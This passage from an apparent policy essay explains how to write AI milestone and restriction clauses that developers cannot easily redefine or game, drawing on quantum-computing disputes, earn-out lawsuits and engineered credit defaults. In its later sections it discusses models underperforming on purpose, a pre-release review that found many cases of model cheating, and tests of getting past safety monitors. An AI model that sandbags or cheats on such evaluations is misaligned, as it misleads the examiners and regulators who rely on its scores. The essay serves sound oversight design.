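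Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Other capability tests have the same asymmetry. A very low perplexity is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high perplexity doesn't show that it is incapable.

His second objection, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company could game the measure at almost no cost by changing its training in ways that make the number worse without making the model weaker. Unlike quantum computing companies, which wanted their scores to go up, the developer here would want a bad score. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable the model is otherwise.

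Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He calculated the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts ECI score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (with a 95% range of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

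Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov doubts that the result would hold under a cap, because companies would then put all their effort into whatever the cap left out. Progress at a fixed perplexity might then be faster than 52%. Still, halving the speed would be a large effect, and a reader of Kaplan's examples alone could conclude that a limit would do almost nothing.

The study is also relevant to whether companies' numbers can be compared. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so a common limit would currently mean something different at each. Ivanov adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and tested every model on text that appeared after its training data ended. The result was nearly the same for web pages, code and other material. He could do this because anyone can run these models. For unreleased models, an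 outside examiner would have to choose the text and run the test inside the company.

Kaplan would still have companies share loss figures, but would add a capability score for the finished model, a test of its ability to get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how far AI has sped up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes related figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These figures don't depend on eliciting a model's abilities, but only the company can collect them, and it would decide what counts as AI's share unless outsiders fixed the definition first. The capability score would cover the progress that perplexity misses, but it would again depend on elicitation, so a company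 close to the limit could stay under it by testing its model less thoroughly.

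## Writing a milestone that is hard to redefine

Anyone who uses the quantum disputes to write better AI milestones relies on an argument with four steps:

1. Quantum computing firms used the freedom that the wording of their milestones left them.
2. Outsiders challenged the results and corrected many of the claims.
3. AI developers face similar incentives.
4. Rules that would have restrained the quantum firms should therefore help with AI.

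### How far the quantum record carries over

The evidence about quantum firms comes mostly from disputes, because few people write about a definition that caused no trouble, so it can't show how often firms exploit loose wording. Some firms chose stricter wording, as IBM did when it moved from "utility" to "advantage". But a drafter mainly needs to know where the gaps are, and together the firms found one in nearly every part of a milestone.

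Outsiders could correct quantum claims partly because classical computing kept improving, which weakened Google's 2019 claim without any change in its wording. Many AI thresholds are fixed, such as a 50% success rate or twice a company's past rate of progress, so a true claim stays true. This makes a reward milestone easier to write, because the payment can be final. It also seems to leave challengers with nothing to do, since they can't weaken the claim by building a faster system.

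Challengers still matter for restriction thresholds. A developer that reports its model as safe claims, in effect, that nobody can get the model to do the dangerous task by any method. A better prompt or tool refutes that claim, just as a better algorithm refutes a quantum firm's claim that nobody can simulate its circuit. A restriction threshold therefore needs to allow new elicitation methods, as a quantum milestone needs to allow new classical rivals.

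AI developers have similar incentives to quantum firms when reaching a milestone brings a reward. A restriction threshold reverses the incentive, because the developer benefits from staying below it. The developer benefits even if nobody hears about the test, whereas a quantum firm has to publish its claim to benefit from it, so critics may have no announcement to refute. A mistake may also hurt people who never dealt with the company. Outsiders usually spend months or years testing a quantum firm's result after it is announced, which would be too late for a dangerous model. Developers should therefore have to report their tests before release, including those in which the model fell short of the threshold.

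The last step has the largest gap. Critics could download IBM's circuits and run them on their own processors, but they can't do the same with a model that its developer keeps private. Even appointed testers depend on what the developer tells them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

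The conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. Fixing the wording in advance and listing the separable parts of a claim should work as well for AI as for quantum computing. Open challenge, however, works only if someone gives the challengers access to the system. In this respect, an AI threshold is less like a published circuit than a contract in which one side controls the event that triggers a payment. Courts and financial markets have long experience with such contracts.

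### Contracts in which one side controls the trigger

A company that buys another may agree to an *earn-out*, a further payment due if the acquired business reaches a target after the sale. The buyer then runs the business and may save money if the business misses the target.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million plus an earn-out of up to $250 million. During the earn-out period, Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so each extra dollar of sales cost it more than it brought in. In 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that a new game would trigger a payment of $191.8 million. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), the Delaware judge Lori Will found that Krafton then locked the studio out of its own publishing platform to prevent the release and dismissed the studio's three leaders on pretexts.

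Revenue is about as clear a score as a contract can have, so better wording of the target would not have helped. The sellers won because a separate clause guaranteed the studio's leaders operational control. Will reinstated the chief executive, Ted Gill, and extended the earn-out period by the length of his absence. But the two sides settled in July 2026, and Gill left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). The developers received larger bonuses under the settlement (Wilson, *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*). An AI contract needs a similar guarantee that the examiner will have access to the model, and a deadline that is extended for as long as either side withholds that access.

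Precise wording can also fail when the world changes. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more for reaching ten milestones. One milestone named a type of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. The FDA then required the robot to take a different route, meant for novel devices. A lower court held that J&J should have pursued the new route and treated approval as equivalent. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026, as Holmes, Halper and Crough (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the court reasoned that the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it, and a court will fill a gap in a contract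 only if nobody could have anticipated the event.

J&J still lost most of the case. Its contract required it to pursue the milestones with the effort it normally gave its own priority devices. The courts compared how J&J treated the Auris robot and Velys, its own orthopaedic robot, and found that it had not met that standard. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

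When a developer wants a high score, it shows how hard it can work to elicit a model's capabilities. A threshold that triggers restrictions could require at least that much effort, since the developer would then prefer a low score.

### A default on purpose

Krafton tried to prevent a payment, but a party can also deliberately trigger one. The buyer of a *credit default swap* pays a regular premium and receives a payout if a named company fails to pay its debts. Traders assume that companies try to avoid defaulting. But by April 2018, the American homebuilder Hovnanian had agreed to default on some of its debt in exchange for a cheap loan from GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone. GSO stood to receive a large swap payout, as IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults* reports.

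The default would have done Hovnanian little harm, because the missed payment was owed to one of its own subsidiaries. The subsidiary was to hold $26 million of Hovnanian's notes, and the terms of new debt prohibited Hovnanian from paying the $1.04 million of interest due on those notes in May, according to Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events*. A columnist in BloombergQuint's *When Cleverness Becomes Manipulation* wrote that a swap now looked like a contract that "pays off $100 if the company wants it to, and $0 if it doesn't".

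The standard swap contract did not prohibit such deals (Fletcher, *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, 2019). The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, warned in its *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that they might still be market manipulation. GSO and a rival fund eventually settled their dispute over the trade, according to *CDO's manipulation* (2018).

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the market's standard terms, then offered an amendment, the *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019). Under it, a missed payment doesn't count if it neither results from nor causes a decline in the company's financial health. ISDA acknowledged that nobody could write a complete definition of an engineered default, so it listed signs of one, such as that "an essential purpose" of the arrangement was to trigger a swap payout, or that the company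 had enough cash to pay.

This closed the gap but had drawbacks. Mondaq's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* objected that the change required a subjective judgment and departed significantly from existing practice. ISDA also accepted that the new test might exclude some missed payments that nobody had arranged for the sake of a swap. An AI milestone with a similar rule about purpose would catch tricks its drafters hadn't thought of, but would also create a new source of dispute between the two sides.

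### Who makes the judgment

In *expert determination*, the parties to a contract agree to accept a specialist's answer to a narrow question, often about accounts. This works well for questions such as how many tasks a model completed, but less well for deciding what "AGI" means, because two equally competent experts could apply the term differently.

ISDA's *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024) describes how the association created Determinations Committees about 15 years earlier because the swap market needs one answer for many contracts at once. Banks and investment funds sit on the committees, and some may hold the swaps in question. Simon Firth, a lawyer who led a review, said that a committee "effectively marks its own homework" (*Law firm of the year*). According to ISDA, the review proposed independent members, published reasons for every material decision, and a right for a simple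 majority to send a question to an independent panel. IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) reports that by May 2025 regulators wanted the committees to be fully independent.

In July 2025 ISDA created a separate governance committee to oversee the judges and change their rules, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025). An AI milestone can separate judging from rule-making from the start, so that the examiner who applies the test cannot rewrite it.

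### Two specimen clauses

Suppose a software company will pay for AI that can complete long programming projects alone, and a regulator wants safeguards on any model that can do so. The clauses below, one per column, measure this ability for both purposes. They adapt METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. They fix the length of the tasks and test whether a model completes more than half of them.

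| Part | Reward milestone | Restriction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Completing long software projects without human help | The same |
| Score | Share of 100 tasks completed at the first attempt; the developer passes if the whole 95% interval is above 50% | The same share; the threshold applies unless the whole 95% interval is below 50% |
| Comparator | Two programmers with five years' experience, no AI, and a bonus for finishing; on average they need 40 to 50 hours for each task | The same programmers and tasks |
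| Verification | The examiner sets unseen tasks, tests the version on sale no more than once a quarter, and publishes every result | The examiner does the same with the most capable version the developer has, without refusals, using at least the tools, computing power and further training behind the developer's best published score |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show a pass; until then, no payment is due | The developer must show that the model is below the threshold; until then, or if it refuses access, the threshold applies |
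| Judge | An examiner whom both sides choose and pay equally, whatever the result | An examiner whom the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on all developers |
| Consequence | The customer pays $10 million within 30 days | The developer may not release the model until the regulator approves its safeguards |

In both clauses, "model" includes any combination of models and software that the developer runs as one system. A result doesn't count under either clause if an essential purpose of the developer's preparations was to change the score without changing what the model can do.

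Long tasks are expensive to set. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The specimen test needs at least 8,000 hours, so at the same rate it would cost about $2.5 million, a quarter of the reward. Several customers could share a bank of tasks, but each use gives the developer another chance to learn what the tasks look like.

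### Why the same test can deny a reward and impose a restriction

Even a perfectly fair test involves some luck. If a model completes a share p of n tasks, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose the model completes 57 of 100 tasks. The standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 0.0495, so the 95% margin of error is 9.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 47.3% to 66.7%. Because the true rate could plausibly be below 50%, the developer hasn't earned the reward. If the model completes only 43 tasks, the interval runs from 33.3% to 52.7%. The true rate could then plausibly be above 50%, so the restriction applies.

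| Tasks completed out of 100 | Reward | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | Not earned | Does not apply |
| 41 to 59 | Not earned | Applies |
| 60 or more | Earned | Applies |

In the middle row, the developer misses the reward and is subject to the restriction. It bears the burden of proof in both cases, since it has to show a high rate to earn the reward and a low rate to avoid the restriction. It controls the model, so it can resolve the doubt more easily than anyone else. With 400 tasks and the same 57%, the lower end of the interval rises to 52.1% and the developer earns the reward. With 400 tasks and 43%, the upper end falls to 47.9% and the restriction doesn't apply.

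The opposite burden of proof would reward poor testing. Suppose a restriction applied only if the whole interval were above 50%. A developer could test its model on ten tasks, see it complete seven, and report an interval of 42% to 98%. The restriction would not apply, because the test was too small to rule out a success rate below 50%.

Under this rule, a model with a true rate of 45% would still face the restriction in about four out of five tests of 100 tasks, and a model with a true rate of 55% would miss the reward equally often. A regulator can justify this if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a safe one. A customer has less reason to insist on that much certainty and might accept a narrower margin in return for a lower price.

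The drafters also need to put the formula in the contract. With 60 successes, the formula above gives a lower end of 50.4%, which passes, but a common alternative that uses exact probabilities gives 49.7%, which fails. If the developer could choose between them after the test, $10 million would depend on that choice.

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks come from only 20 codebases, a model that can't handle one codebase may fail five tasks for the same reason, so the true uncertainty is greater. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the examiner uses poor tools and the model completes 35 tasks, the upper end is 44%, which looks safe, but the interval doesn't include how much better tools would have raised the score.

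### Trying the known moves

| Move | Do the clauses stop it? |
|---|---|
| Changing the goal or score after seeing the result | Yes, if the rules on amendments hold |
| Choosing a weak comparator | Mostly, though unusually slow programmers would make easy tasks look long |
| Practising for the test | Partly; unseen tasks may still resemble the training tasks |
| Repeating the test until a lucky pass | Mostly |
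| Reading "model" narrowly | Mostly |
| Pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model | Yes, because the pass mark doesn't depend on competitors |
| Delaying the test | Yes for the restriction; a customer could still delay a reward |
| Eliciting the ability half-heartedly | Partly |
| Hiding the most capable version | No, unless somebody finds out |
| Model underperforming on purpose | Partly |

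The clauses limit testing to once a quarter because repeated tests make it more likely that a model passes by luck. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 3% chance of completing 60 or more tasks in one test. If the developer could run the test ten times and report the best result, the chance would be 25%. Four tests a year still give it an 11% chance, so a cautious customer would allow fewer tests or require two passes in a row.

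Under these clauses, a customer can still delay the reward by refusing to agree on an examiner. Krafton's case suggests that the contract can prevent this by naming a body to appoint the examiner if the parties haven't done so within 30 days, and by extending the developer's deadline by the length of any delay.

The rule on elicitation borrows J&J's standard, but a developer can weaken it by publishing fewer high scores. The examiner should therefore be able to try other methods, including ones that outsiders suggest. An attacker may still find a better method a year later, and that success should reopen the finding, much as a faster classical program reopens a claim of quantum advantage.

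Counting only first attempts suits a customer but may understate the danger, since an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that completes 30% of tasks on the first attempt would complete 83% within five. Real attempts usually fail for related reasons, so the gain would be smaller, but a regulator could still sensibly lower the pass mark or count the best of several attempts.

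A hidden version is the hardest problem, because the examiner has to ask the developer which version is the most capable, and a dishonest developer can name the wrong one. Better wording of the milestone won't solve this, but access to training records would help, as would protection for employees who report a false answer and a penalty larger than the gain from an early release.

Examiners can partly guard against a model that underperforms on purpose by reviewing its reasoning. METR used AI to do this for GPT-5 and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. This check works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the developer shares it with examiners, so the restriction clause should require the developer to share it.

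### When a fixed definition grows old

One objection to fixing the wording is that AI changes too quickly. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. At the pace METR reported in November, the best public models will take about two months to go from 27 hours to the specimen clauses' 40, and will reach 400 within another year.

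Ageing does less harm to the reward clause than to the restriction clause, because the customer doesn't need the reward test again once it has received what it paid for. But if every new model is far above the restriction threshold, regulators can no longer use it to distinguish the most dangerous ones, and would have to delay every release or start granting exceptions. A definition can also stop making sense, as J&J's milestone did when the FDA closed the regulatory route it named.

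Some revision is therefore necessary. The drafters have four main ways to keep it honest, and each fails in a different situation.

One safeguard is to apply changes to a milestone only to future systems. The swap market did something similar after Hovnanian. Traders could use the new definition in new contracts, and a separate protocol let them extend it to existing ones, as Simmons & Simmons' *ISDA publishes Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Protocol (the NTCE Protocol)* explains. They could join the protocol between September 2019 and late January 2020, according to ISDA (2019), but no trader could change an existing contract alone. The rule offers less protection in AI, because a developer that releases a model every few months can loosen a threshold today and benefit soon afterwards. Requiring a year's notice of changes would help, but it would also keep known mistakes in force for a year.

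When a milestone's definition changes, examiners can score the same models under both the old and new versions. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's 2026 update added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and produced an estimate of much faster AI progress. Scoring the same models on both sets of tasks separates the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks. A milestone contract must also specify what happens if the two results conflict. During a transition, the developer could have to pass both versions to earn a reward, while a restriction could apply if the model reaches the milestone under either. The main drawback is paying for two expensive tests. Double scoring also becomes impossible if the old test depends on something that no longer exists.

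A milestone can require the developer to get an outsider's consent before changing it. This is the strongest protection if the outsider would lose from a bad change, but it is weak if both parties would gain at somebody else's expense. OpenAI and Microsoft could agree to drop their AGI clause because it was their contract, but two developers shouldn't be able to loosen a safety threshold for each other. A change to a restriction threshold should need the regulator's consent, given only after the regulator has published the proposal and heard objections.

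Definitions can also expire, which forces everyone to review them. But whoever benefits from the expiry has a reason to delay the replacement. A buyer like Krafton could save money by stalling until a reward expires, and a developer could escape a restriction the same way. A reward should therefore stay available past its expiry date for as long as the customer delayed the test, and a restriction should stay in force until the regulator approves a new one.

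Consent matters most, because a developer that can make changes alone can also shorten the notice period or move the expiry date. Scoring under both definitions comes next, since it lets outsiders see how much a change matters. The specimen clauses could combine them as follows:

> A change takes effect only if the customer (for the reward) or the regulator (for the restriction) consents in writing. It applies only to models whose training begins at least six months later. For the first year, the examiner scores every model under both versions and publishes the results. The developer may hold itself to a stricter version at any time.

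The examiner should still be able to remove a broken task without waiting six months, as long as the same correction applies to every past result. If the correction changes an outcome, the examiner should publish the totals from before and after it.

Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold is a realistic test of the specimen rule, because it came a week before the company's models may have crossed that threshold. Under the rule, the old wording would still have applied to those models, and outsiders would have seen whether the new wording changed the finding. If the change only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would have lost little by waiting.

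The phrase "models whose training begins" leaves one more gap. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, so they could call the same system new or old, depending on which rule they want. The contract can close most of this gap by dating a model from the start of its earliest training run. A developer could then keep using a favourable old definition for years by building on an old model, though the expiry date limits how long this can last.
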